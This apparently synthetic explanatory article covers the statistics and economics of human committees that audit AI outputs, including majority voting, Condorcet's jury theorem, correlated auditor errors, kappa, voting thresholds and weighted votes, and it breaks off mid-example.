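# Human committees that audit AI outputs: accuracy, cost and incentives

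## What does a committee of human auditors do?

In an audit of AI outputs, people called auditors judge whether what a model has produced is acceptable. The output might be a chatbot's answer, a label on a photograph or a summary of a legal file. Auditors make mistakes, so organisations often ask several of them to judge the same output and combine their votes. These auditors form a committee, and their combined decision is the verdict.

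A committee audit takes a sample from a stream of AI outputs, has some number of auditors judge each sampled output, and uses a rule to turn their votes into a verdict. The sample can be the whole stream if the budget allows. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes this as *n* sampled items with *m* judgments on each, at a cost that grows with *m* × *n*. It uses a majority vote, so the verdict is whatever more than half of the committee said, and it keeps *m* odd to avoid ties.

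The method grew out of crowdsourced labelling, in which researchers pay many people small sums to label data. Researchers combined several crowdworkers' labels to build ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train and test image recognition, and took a majority vote on each item in test sets for language understanding. Dorner and Hardt describe the same practice in checks of model outputs, for example in safety evaluations of Meta's Llama 2 and in OpenAssistant, a project that merged users' rankings of model answers into one consensus ranking. On many labelling platforms, an AI now suggests labels and people verify or correct them.

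*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a large audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to EBU and BBC, 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to these questions, plus 353 answers to questions that individual broadcasters had added. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context and two other qualities, each on a scale from no issues to significant issues, with the option to answer "don't know". Staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also used five criteria when they scored repeated chatbot answers to 22 questions for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. In most of the mathematics of committees, an auditor can only flag an output as bad or pass it.

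### Hits, false alarms and a running example

Suppose a company has 10,000 answers from a chatbot, and 10% of them are wrong (the base rate). Each auditor is right 80% of the time on both good and bad answers, and each judgment costs $2. Auditing every answer once costs $20,000, and having five auditors judge each answer costs $100,000.

An auditor's detection rate is the share of bad outputs that the auditor flags, here 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the auditor flags, here 20%. The two rates add up to 100% in this example, but they don't have to. A suspicious auditor will have a higher detection rate and a higher false-alarm rate than a trusting one. A committee's two rates are calculated the same way from its verdicts.

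How often a flag is correct depends heavily on the share of answers that are wrong. One auditor who reads all 10,000 answers will flag about 800 of the 1,000 wrong ones and about 1,800 of the 9,000 right ones, so fewer than a third of the 2,600 flags point to a real error. If half the answers had been wrong, four in five of the same auditor's flags would have been correct.

Plain accuracy is a misleading score here. An auditor who passes all 10,000 answers without reading them is right on 9,000, or 90%, while one who does the job honestly is right on only 80%. The first auditor's detection rate is zero, which is why it helps to keep the two rates separate.

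The numbers are illustrative, but they are not far from measured values. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise above 20% in many datasets of human preferences between AI answers. This makes an auditor with 80% accuracy believable, although a disputed preference is not quite the same as a factual mistake. EBU (2025) reported major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers in the news audit, which came from the free assistants of spring 2025.

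The estimate of $2 per judgment needs the most caution. The median advertised rate on one job board, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026. At that rate, $2 pays for 2 minutes and 24 seconds of work, which is enough to check a short answer with an obvious flaw but far too little for the news audit, where journalists reported that a single answer could take multiple hours to check. A judgment that took three hours would cost $150.

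### Four purposes

How good the auditors need to be, and how many of them, depends on what the verdicts are for.

The most demanding purpose of an audit is to judge each output correctly. A hospital that uses an AI to pre-label its scans wants to remove the errors from that batch. The committee therefore has to judge every scan rather than a sample, and a false alarm on one scan doesn't offset a missed error on another.

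An organisation may instead want to estimate the AI's overall error rate. That was the aim of the news audit. A random sample is enough for this, and single verdicts matter only through their total. The trouble is that misses and false alarms rarely cancel. In the running example one auditor flags 26% of the answers although only 10% are wrong, because good answers are nine times as common as bad ones and supply most of the flags. A larger sample does not cure this: a million answers would also come out at about 26%. What does cure it is knowing the auditor's two rates. Subtract the false-alarm rate from the share flagged, then divide by the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

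(0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10

With that correction, judging 1,000 randomly chosen answers once each, for $2,000, would give an estimate within about 4.5 percentage points of the truth 19 times in 20. This assumes that the organisation knows both rates, but it usually has to estimate them too.

The news audit dealt with auditor error differently. Project teams at each broadcaster reviewed every issue that a journalist had marked as significant to check that the evidence supported it. A second review like this can remove false alarms, but it does much less to catch problems the first reader missed, because nobody goes back to those answers. If anything, it probably lowers the final error rate.

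Auditors can be fairly inaccurate and still compare two models correctly. If one model is wrong on 10% of its answers and another on 15%, auditors who are right 80% of the time will flag 26% of the first model's answers and 29% of the second's. The gap shrinks from five points to three, but the better model still has fewer answers flagged. Dorner and Hardt derive the general rule for two classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes. If the true gap in accuracy is ε and each label is right with probability *q*, the expected gap on the test is (2*q* − 1)ε, which is positive whenever labels are right more than half the time.

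The ranking can go wrong if the auditors' mistakes systematically favour the worse model, which could happen with chatbots. Evaluators at Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, found ChatGPT's long, well-structured answers convincing on a first reading and noticed the factual errors only when they dug deeper. A hurried committee might well judge the more fluent model more leniently. The news audit hid the assistants' names from the journalists, which prevents favouritism based on the name but not on fluency. But some of the gaps it found between assistants were so wide that auditor error can hardly explain them. The journalists found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and 24% of ChatGPT's.

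Finally, people legitimately differ on some outputs, such as a joke that some readers find offensive. Here the purpose of the audit is to record the spread of human opinion, which a majority vote discards. A comment that three of five people call toxic gets the same verdict as one that all five call toxic. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) notes that most researchers use only one to five raters per item. By contrast, one of the datasets used in the paper has 123 raters for only 350 chatbot conversations.

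Different purposes can call for opposite ways of spending a labelling budget. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, one label on each of many items beats several labels on fewer items for picking the better of two classifiers. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied model comparisons that take disagreement into account, and found that the smallest sufficient budgets almost always involved more than ten responses per item.

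### Agreement corrected for chance

In a real audit, the organisation doesn't know which answers are wrong, so it cannot directly measure any auditor's detection rate. It can measure how often auditors agree, but raw agreement is misleading when most outputs are good. For example, two people who each flag 1% of answers at random will agree on about 98% of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that two auditors would reach by chance if each kept to his or her own overall rate of flagging:

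κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Auditors A and B from the running example both read all 10,000 answers, and their mistakes are independent. Both flag 640 of the wrong answers (80% of 80% of 1,000) and 360 of the right ones (20% of 20% of 9,000), for a total of 1,000. The other cells are calculated the same way.

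| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| **A passes** | 1,600 | 5,800 | 7,400 |
| **Total** | 2,600 | 7,400 | 10,000 |

The two auditors agree on 6,800 of the 10,000 answers, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.68. Each flags 26% and passes 74%, so they would agree by chance on 0.26² + 0.74², or about 0.615. Kappa is then 0.065 / 0.385, or about 0.17. On a widely used scale, anything up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, which sounds low for two people who are each right four times in five.

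Much of that low score comes from the base rate. If half the answers were wrong, the same two auditors would still agree 68% of the time, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.36. So it makes little sense to compare kappas between audits with different base rates, or to set one pass mark for all of them. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the auditors are right, since two auditors who believe the same false rumour agree perfectly about it. Committees of more than two can use related measures such as Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing judgments.

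### Error, money and effort

Whoever runs an audit has to balance three things: the errors left in the verdicts, the money spent, and the effort the auditors put in. If the 80% were a fixed fact about auditors, only error and money would matter, and the problem would be purely statistical. Each extra auditor would improve accuracy by less than the one before, and the organisation would stop adding auditors when the next one was no longer worth $2.

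An auditor's detection rate depends on how thoroughly they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this with an AI model that reviewed another AI's drafts and had to look up each line it wanted to verify, so its lookups could be counted. It caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine, which was enough to cover every line. There were only 25 defective drafts at each setting, so the percentages are rough, and the result may not carry over to people. Organisations usually have no count of what a human auditor checked, only the vote and perhaps how long the page was open.

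Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party pays another for work it cannot fully observe. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models this problem for people who review AI suggestions. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. The auditor chooses an effort level *e*, bears a cost that rises increasingly steeply with *e*, and catches an AI error with probability *q*(*e*), which rises with effort but with diminishing returns. The reviewed work is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). The model has no false alarms, so it is more favorable to auditors than the running example.

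Suppose the AI's error rate is *p* = 0.10. An auditor who submits its answers unread delivers 90% accuracy, and one who catches 80% of the errors delivers 98%. The diligent auditor's work adds only those eight percentage points, because both auditors submit the same answer in the nine cases out of ten where the AI is right.

Liu and colleagues model carelessness differently. Their auditors choose between two AI answers without a suggestion, and a careless judgment is a coin flip. Under this model, an 80% auditor in the running example could be either of two people. One reads everything and is right 80% of the time because the material is hard. The other is right 90% of the time when reading, but reads only three quarters of the answers and flips a coin on the rest (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80). A second opinion would help with both, but better pay or closer checking would help only with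 the one who skips answers.

A committee's accuracy depends on how much effort its auditors make, as well as on how their votes are counted. The usual formulas take each auditor's detection rate as given, but real auditors may adjust their effort to the pay, the chance that someone checks them against questions with known answers, how often the AI has been wrong lately, and the size of the committee. Someone who knows that four other people are reading the same answer has less reason to read it closely, so a company that spends $100,000 on five judgments per answer could get a lower detection rate from each auditor than if it had spent $20,000 on one.

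## How much accuracy does each extra auditor add?

We assume for now that auditors work as carefully in a committee as they do alone. The value of an extra auditor is then a matter of probability, and the starting point is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785.

Condorcet's jury theorem covers a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every member has the same probability *p* > 1/2 of being right and that votes are independent, so one member's mistake gives no clue about whether another member is mistaken. Under these assumptions, a larger odd-numbered group is more likely to choose correctly than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

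Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, write the probability of a correct majority among *n* people as

P(*n*, *p*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs over every *i* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick which *i* of the *n* people are right. Take three auditors who are each right 80% of the time. All three are right on 51.2% of answers. Exactly two are right on 38.4%, because there are three possible pairs and each has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2. The majority is therefore right on 89.6%.

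| Auditors per answer | Cost for 10,000 answers | Correct verdicts, 80% auditors | Correct verdicts, 60% auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | $60,000 | 89.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | $100,000 | 94.2% | 68.3% |
| 7 | $140,000 | 96.7% | 71.0% |
| 9 | $180,000 | 98.0% | 73.3% |

Returns diminish because two extra auditors can change a verdict only when the committee was split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. Among 80% auditors, such close splits become rarer as the committee grows. Going from *n* to *n* + 2 auditors adds exactly

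C(*n*, *m*) [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ (2*p* − 1), where *m* = (*n* + 1)/2

When each auditor is right 80% of the time, each extra pair adds less than 64% as much accuracy as the previous pair. In the running example, every extra pair costs $40,000. The first prevents 960 wrong verdicts, at about $42 per error prevented, while the pair that takes the committee from seven to nine prevents about 138, at roughly $290 per error.

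For auditors who are 60% accurate, the gains from adding more shrink more slowly, but they are small from the start. It takes 17 of these auditors to match one who is 80% accurate, which costs $34 per answer instead of $2.

The assumption of equal accuracy matters too. If two auditors who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 80% of the time, and all three votes count equally, the committee is right only 74.4% of the time. The company has tripled its spending and gets less accurate verdicts than the best auditor would give alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* treats unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that bigger groups decide better.

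### When bad outputs are rare

In the running example, only 1,000 of the 10,000 answers are wrong. The same majority formula gives the committee's accuracy on both good and bad answers, because each auditor is right 80% of the time on either kind.

| Auditors | Errors caught, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 9,000 | Share of answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,800 | 26.0% | 31% |
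| 3 | 896 | 936 | 18.3% | 49% |
| 5 | 942 | 521 | 14.6% | 64% |
| 7 | 967 | 300 | 12.7% | 76% |
| 9 | 980 | 176 | 11.6% | 85% |

Most of the benefit of adding auditors comes from fewer false alarms. Nine auditors catch 180 more errors than one auditor and raise about 1,600 fewer false alarms. If someone has to investigate every flag, avoiding those false alarms could matter more than catching the extra errors.

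The last column is calculated using odds. Before the audit, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 4 for one auditor, about 16 for a committee of five and about 50 for a committee of nine. So when a committee of nine flags an answer, the odds that it is wrong are about 50 to 9, or 85%. If only 1% of answers were wrong, the starting odds would be 1 to 99, and only about a third of the nine-person committee's flags would be right.

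Equal accuracy on good and bad answers is a convenient assumption but hardly a typical case. Real auditors may well miss most errors and rarely raise a false alarm. If each auditor catches 40% of wrong answers and flags 5% of right ones, each is right on 89.5% of all answers. A committee of five that decides by majority vote is right on 93.1%, but it catches only 32% of the wrong answers, and a committee of nine catches 27%. When most auditors miss an error, the majority overrules the minority who saw it. Condorcet's theorem still applies to the good answers, where each auditor is nearly always right, but on the bad ones, where each is usually wrong, adding auditors makes the majority less accurate. Flagging an answer on fewer than half the votes would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

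### Effective votes

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to defend. Hiding auditors' votes from each other stops them from copying, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because their mistakes can still have a common cause.

*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives the example of a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent, without letting them talk to one another. The advisers all read the same public data. If those data make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the advisers will be wrong together, however many the government consults. A shared theory or weather that gives everyone a headache can have the same effect. Auditors of AI outputs might all have used the same outdated reference page, followed the same vague instruction, or seen the same AI suggestion.

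A standard way to express the loss is to ask how many independent votes would be worth as much as the committee's partly duplicated ones. Score each auditor 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct judgment. Each score has variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). If the scores are independent, the average of *n* of them has variance *v*/*n*. If every pair of scores has correlation *r*, each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of *rv*, and the variance of the average becomes

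[*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*] / *n*² = *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

An average of independent votes would have this variance if their number were

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes this formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With *r* = 0.1, five auditors provide 3.6 effective votes, nine provide 5, and a hundred provide 9.2. The number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 10 here. When pairs of auditors have different correlations, *r* is the average correlation.

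This *r* measures correlation between auditors' mistakes, not agreement between their votes. Auditors A and B in the running example made independent mistakes, so their *r* is zero. They still agreed more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.17, because both were responding to the same good and bad answers.

Effective votes measure how steady an average is, so they suit a committee that averages its members' ratings on a scale. A majority verdict depends on how often more than half the auditors are wrong on the same answer, and the average correlation between pairs doesn't determine that. Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme example in which a bare majority of the voters is right each time, with its members chosen at random. With nine voters, the majority is always right even though each voter is right only five times in nine.

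Pairwise correlations do give a guaranteed minimum for majority accuracy, which the economist Krishna Ladha proved in 1992. When auditors are equally accurate, his bound can be rewritten in terms of the number of effective votes, *m*:

majority accuracy ≥ (*p* − ½)² / [(*p* − ½)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*]

The guarantee is weak. For nine independent auditors who are each right 80% of the time, the guaranteed accuracy of a majority vote is 83.5%, although its true accuracy is 98.0%. If the auditors' errors are correlated at *r* = 0.1, the guaranteed accuracy falls to 73.8%, which is lower than the accuracy of a single auditor.

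### Hard items

The most ordinary reason auditors make the same mistakes is that some answers are harder to judge than others. Suppose auditors are right only 30% of the time on a tenth of the answers, perhaps because the error looks plausible and the correct fact sounds odd. On the rest, they are right about 85.6% of the time. Each auditor's overall accuracy is still 80%, and their mistakes on any given answer are independent.

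Nine such auditors reach the right verdict on 99.5% of the easy answers but only 9.9% of the hard ones. Their overall accuracy is 90.6%, compared with 98.0% for nine fully independent auditors. Adding more auditors hardly helps, as accuracy peaks at 90.6% with eleven and then slowly falls towards 90%, because a very large committee gets every easy answer right and every hard one wrong.

Effective votes would overstate the accuracy of a very large committee here. The correlation between two auditors' mistakes is about 0.174, so a committee can have at most 5.8 effective votes. Five independent auditors reach 94.2% accuracy. Someone who treated 5.8 as a number of independent auditors would therefore expect about 95% from a very large committee, but the limit is 90%.

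A different kind of dependence can produce the same correlation but a worse result. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses a model in which each voter follows an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges independently. For auditors, the leader could be a website that many of them consult. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two voters' mistakes is π². Setting π to 5/12, or about 42%, gives a correlation of 0.174, the same as for the hard items.

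| Auditors | Independent mistakes | A tenth of items hard | Shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.5% | 87.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| Very many | 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

When the shared source is wrong, each auditor is right only 47% of the time, so a very large committee repeats the source's mistake. Overall, it is no more accurate than one auditor. This committee is most accurate with nine auditors.

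Dietrich and Spiekermann state the general rule that, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems each member is more likely than not to get right, plus half the share on which each member has an even chance. If advisers are usually right on 80% of problems and usually wrong on the rest, the group's accuracy approaches 80% as more advisers are added. Dietrich and Spiekermann also show that a large group can be less accurate than one person. If people are right 99% of the time on half the problems and 49% of the time on the rest, an individual is right 74% of the time, but a very large group is right only about half the time.

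The results are worse if the hard answers are mainly the wrong ones, which seems likely when a chatbot writes its mistakes as fluently as everything else. Suppose the hard tenth in this example consists of the 1,000 wrong answers. One auditor would catch 300 of them, while nine auditors, at a cost of $180,000, would catch only 99. The nine auditors' overall accuracy would be 90.6%, compared with 90% for an auditor who passes every answer without reading it.

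### How correlated are people's mistakes?

Measurements of *r* for people are scarcer than the mathematics would suggest, and the ones below come from tasks that only resemble auditing.

Kohli mainly studied AI judges, and found that nine of them provided only about two effective votes. For comparison, he made the same estimate for people, using three sets of 1,000 language puzzles, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each puzzle had answers from 100 people. Samples of ten answers per puzzle provided 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes in the three sets. By the formula above, these figures imply correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. Nine human auditors with correlations in that range would provide between 3.9 and 5.5 effective votes.

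These estimates may well be too low for an audit. Kohli counted a label as a mistake if it differed from the majority of the same 100 people, so errors that most of them shared, which an audit should catch, counted as correct answers.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) analysed an experiment in which ten people saw 1,280 pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose among 16 categories. The pictures were deliberately confusing, with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. Each was meant to show a known object, so responses could be scored as right or wrong. Cohen's kappa, applied to these scores, averaged 0.331 between people. For two equally accurate people, this kappa equals *r*. Nine auditors with that correlation would provide about 2.5 effective votes, and a committee of any size could provide no more than about three.

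Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain kappa in terms of copying. Although nobody copied in the experiment, a kappa of 0.33 between two equally accurate people is what would result if one copied the other's response a third of the time and answered independently otherwise.

Checking a chatbot's claims is very different from glimpsing odd pictures, and those pictures were chosen to mislead. Values of *r* between 0.1 and 0.3 seem reasonable for planning an audit. Nine auditors would then give 5 effective votes at 0.1 and 2.6 at 0.3. An organisation could measure its own *r* with gold questions, whose right answers it already knows, but it would need a lot of them. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is about 0.2 wide, as wide as the range from 0.1 to 0.3. They recommend at least 1,000 items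 per person, which would cost $2,000 per auditor at the running example's price.

Even a good measurement of *r* applies only to the pool of people it came from. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers. Each panel's combined scores were reliable by the usual statistical test. But the experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than an AI judge did, and the AI judge's correlation with the crowdworkers was only 0.03 to 0.07. Hiring more crowdworkers would have made their combined scores more stable without bringing them closer to the experts' view.

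Extra auditors can still be worth paying for when the purpose is to learn what people in general think, though the average opinion can be wrong about a fact. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), larger groups of human raters tracked the average opinion of the remaining participants much better than smaller groups did.

### Averaging bias, a mistake that auditors share

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied a mistake that many auditors seem to make in the same direction when judging summaries. Researchers usually call a summary faithful only if the source document supports every sentence, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that people pass a summary when most of it is right.

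They took four collections of summaries in which people had given each summary one overall verdict. Because there were no human verdicts on individual sentences, they had five AI judges mark every sentence as supported or unsupported. Then they combined the marks by taking either the minimum or the mean. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0 under the minimum, which follows the strict rule, and 0.67 under the mean, which gives partial credit. If people apply the strict rule and the AI judges are accurate enough, the human verdicts should correlate more strongly with the minimum than with the mean.

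In two of the collections, the mean was the better match for all five AI judges. In the largest, HaluEval, with 20,000 summaries, the most accurate judge's marks correlated at 0.47 with the human verdicts when averaged and at 0.39 under the strict rule. In the other two collections, the mean was the better match for three of the five judges, usually by a small margin. A simulation suggested that small gaps don't rule out the bias. In one of those collections, the gap would be only 0.03 even if people had averaged on 60% of the summaries.

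Zhang and colleagues tested whether the AI judges' errors could have produced this pattern. A single false alarm on a good sentence sends the minimum to zero but barely moves the mean, so errors like this would favour the mean even if the people had been strict. The researchers calculated how much error their test could tolerate and checked 492 sentences by hand. The judges' error rates ranged from about 10% to 29%, and each was within the limit for its collection.

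The researchers also looked for human mistakes directly. In HaluEval, 14% of the summaries that people had passed contained at least one sentence that all five AI judges flagged. The researchers reviewed 25 of these summaries and confirmed that 24 of the 27 flagged sentences were unsupported. Across all four collections, they confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences. This is fairly convincing evidence that people let bad sentences through, although the samples are small, the researchers did the reviewing, and some of the confirmed errors were stray website text rather than false claims.

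Adding auditors does not correct a habit like this. If each auditor fails only 30% of the summaries that have a single bad sentence, a majority of nine will fail about 10% of them. Kohli's method would not detect the problem either, because it treats the majority's answer as correct.

A more promising approach is to change the question, so that auditors give a verdict on each sentence and the organisation applies the strict rule itself. Some of the bias may remain, since Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared human verdicts on single sentences with AI verdicts on the smaller claims inside them. False alarms also accumulate across sentences. If an auditor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each good sentence, the strict rule will fail 40% of ten-sentence summaries in which every sentence is good.

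### Making auditors more independent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group as diverse when its members reach their judgments from different sources. Two auditors who are equally accurate for different reasons will tend to make mistakes on different answers. A nurse and a pharmacist who check a chatbot's medical advice may each be right 80% of the time but miss different errors. Two pharmacists who trained at the same school are more likely to miss the same errors. Adding auditors with different backgrounds helps only if they are accurate enough, as the committee with two 60% auditors showed.

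Auditors should also vote before they talk. Discussion lets them pool what they know, which can make each of them more accurate, but it also gives them the same sources, so they make more of the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann still think discussion is valuable because it can turn a hard problem into an easy one, which extra votes cannot do. Collecting separate votes first at least gives the organisation a record of who disagreed before anyone was persuaded.

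Having auditors work separately does little if they all consult the same web page. An organisation could ask one auditor to check the sources that the chatbot cites, another to look for the same fact elsewhere, and a third to redo any calculations. This won't make them fully independent, because two news sites may have copied the same press release.

These recommendations rest on theorems, which don't show how much any of the recommendations would lower *r* in a real audit. But the potential saving is large. Three auditors with *r* = 0.05 provide 2.7 effective votes for $6 an answer, while nine with *r* = 0.33 provide 2.5 for $18. An organisation could pay each of the three auditors three times the usual rate without spending more than it would on the nine.

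## How should votes be combined when auditors disagree?

Every committee so far has decided by majority vote, which gives each auditor an equal say and treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. An organisation can change either assumption without hiring anyone.

### How many flags should it take?

A committee of three could flag an answer when at least one auditor objects, when at least two object, or only when all three do. If one objection is enough, a wrong answer gets through only when all three auditors miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But only 51.2% of good answers pass (0.8³), because all three auditors have to approve them. Here are the results for the 10,000 answers in the running example.

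| Rule for three 80% auditors | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors missed, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if anyone objects | 99.2% | 48.8% | 8 | 4,392 |
| Flag if two object (majority) | 89.6% | 10.4% | 104 | 936 |
| Flag only if all object | 51.2% | 0.8% | 488 | 72 |

The best voting rule depends on how much more a miss costs than a false alarm. Switching from a majority rule to "flag if anyone objects" catches 96 more errors but adds 3,456 false alarms, or 36 for each extra error caught, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 36 times as much as a false alarm. Switching from unanimity to a majority adds only 2.25 false alarms per extra error caught. If a false alarm costs $10 to investigate, the majority rule is the cheapest of the three when a miss costs between $22.50 and $360.

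The same cut-offs follow from the odds that an answer is wrong. As before, these start at 1 to 9. Each flag from an auditor who is right 80% of the time multiplies them by 4, and each pass divides them by 4. One flag and two passes give odds of 1 to 36, and two flags and one pass give 4 to 9. The organisation should flag an answer when these odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The base rate therefore matters as much as the costs. If half the answers were wrong, the majority rule would be best only when a miss cost between 0.25 and 4 times as much as a false alarm.

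Breast-cancer screening provides real figures for the lowest threshold. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each read by two radiologists. The first radiologist's recalls found 616 cancers and produced 2,312 false positives. Adding the second radiologist's recalls raised the totals to 698 cancers and 2,842 false positives. Each extra cancer found came with about 6.5 extra false positives, which seems worthwhile, at least before counting the second radiologist's time.

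Majority voting works poorly for the cautious auditors of the previous section, who each catch 40% of wrong answers and flag 5% of good ones. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows that to improve on both rates at once, a group must set its threshold between its members' false-alarm rate and their detection rate, which here means between 5% and 40% of the votes. A majority vote requires more than 50%, which is why nine such auditors caught only 27% of the errors. If three flags out of nine are enough, the same group does better than a single auditor on both rates, catching 77% of the errors and flagging 0.8% of the good answers.

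Evidence from radiology also suggests that groups can raise detection and lower false positives at the same time. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* compared three ways of pooling radiologists' judgments. All three improved both rates as the groups grew, though the gains levelled off at around nine radiologists.

The number of votes needed to flag an output has to fit the auditors' instructions. Marshall and colleagues assume that members have already adjusted their caution to the costs. Under that assumption, members rarely flag anything when false alarms are expensive, so the group needs a low threshold to compensate. If auditors' habits are fixed, expensive false alarms call for a high threshold instead. A manager who tells auditors to flag only what they are sure about, and also requires a unanimous vote to flag, counts the cost of false alarms twice.

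### Giving better auditors more weight

In the previous section, an 80% auditor did better alone than in a committee with two 60% auditors, because all three votes counted equally. Weighted voting fixes this. An auditor who is right with probability *p* gets the weight

*w* = ln [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

which is the logarithm of the odds that the auditor is right. The committee adds the weights of those who flag, subtracts the weights of those who pass, and flags the answer if the total is positive. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes. The result requires known accuracies, independent votes, and answers that are equally likely to be good or bad.

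Suppose the 80% auditor flags an answer and the two 60% auditors pass it. The weights are ln 4, or 1.386, and ln 1.5, or 0.405, so the total is

1.386 − 0.405 − 0.405 ≈ 0.58

and the committee flags the answer. Turned back into odds, 0.58 is about 1.78 to 1, so the strong auditor is right with a probability of 64%. Overruling this auditor would take four 60% auditors who all disagreed. The two in this committee can never change the verdict, so its accuracy is back to 80%, and the company is paying $6 for a verdict it could have had for $2.

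When good and bad answers are not equally common, the committee also adds the logarithm of the starting odds that an answer is wrong. If 10% of answers are wrong, it adds ln(1/9), or −2.20, and the total in the example drops to −1.62. The answer then has a 16% chance of being wrong. A committee trying to maximize correct verdicts would pass it, but one that considers a miss more than about five times as bad as a false alarm would still flag it.

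Flags and passes can also need different weights. A flag from one of the cautious auditors above multiplies the odds by 8, while a pass multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so one flag outweighs four passes.

Poor estimates of auditors' accuracy produce poor weights. An organisation could test auditors on questions with known answers, but an auditor who is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten, and the formula would then give that person infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more modest weight, the measured accuracy minus one half, which works even after very few tests but can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert. Another remedy is to start with a prior belief about accuracy. If that prior treats all accuracies as equally likely, ten correct answers out of ten give odds of 11 to 1 that the auditor's next answer is right.

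### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had medical records in mind, where clinicians may record different things about the same patient. The method relies on accurate auditors tending to agree with each other.

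Suppose auditors A, B and C judge ten answers. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that half of all answers are wrong and that each auditor is as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones.

| Answer | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| 2 | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
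| 6 | flag | pass | flag | flag |
| 7 | pass | flag | pass | pass |
| 8 | flag | flag | pass | flag |
| 9 | pass | pass | flag | pass |
| 10 | flag | pass | pass | pass |

1. Guess the labels. The majority vote will do as a start.
2. Estimate each auditor's accuracy against these guesses. A differs from the majority once, so A seems to be 90% accurate. B and C each differ twice, so they seem to be 80% accurate.
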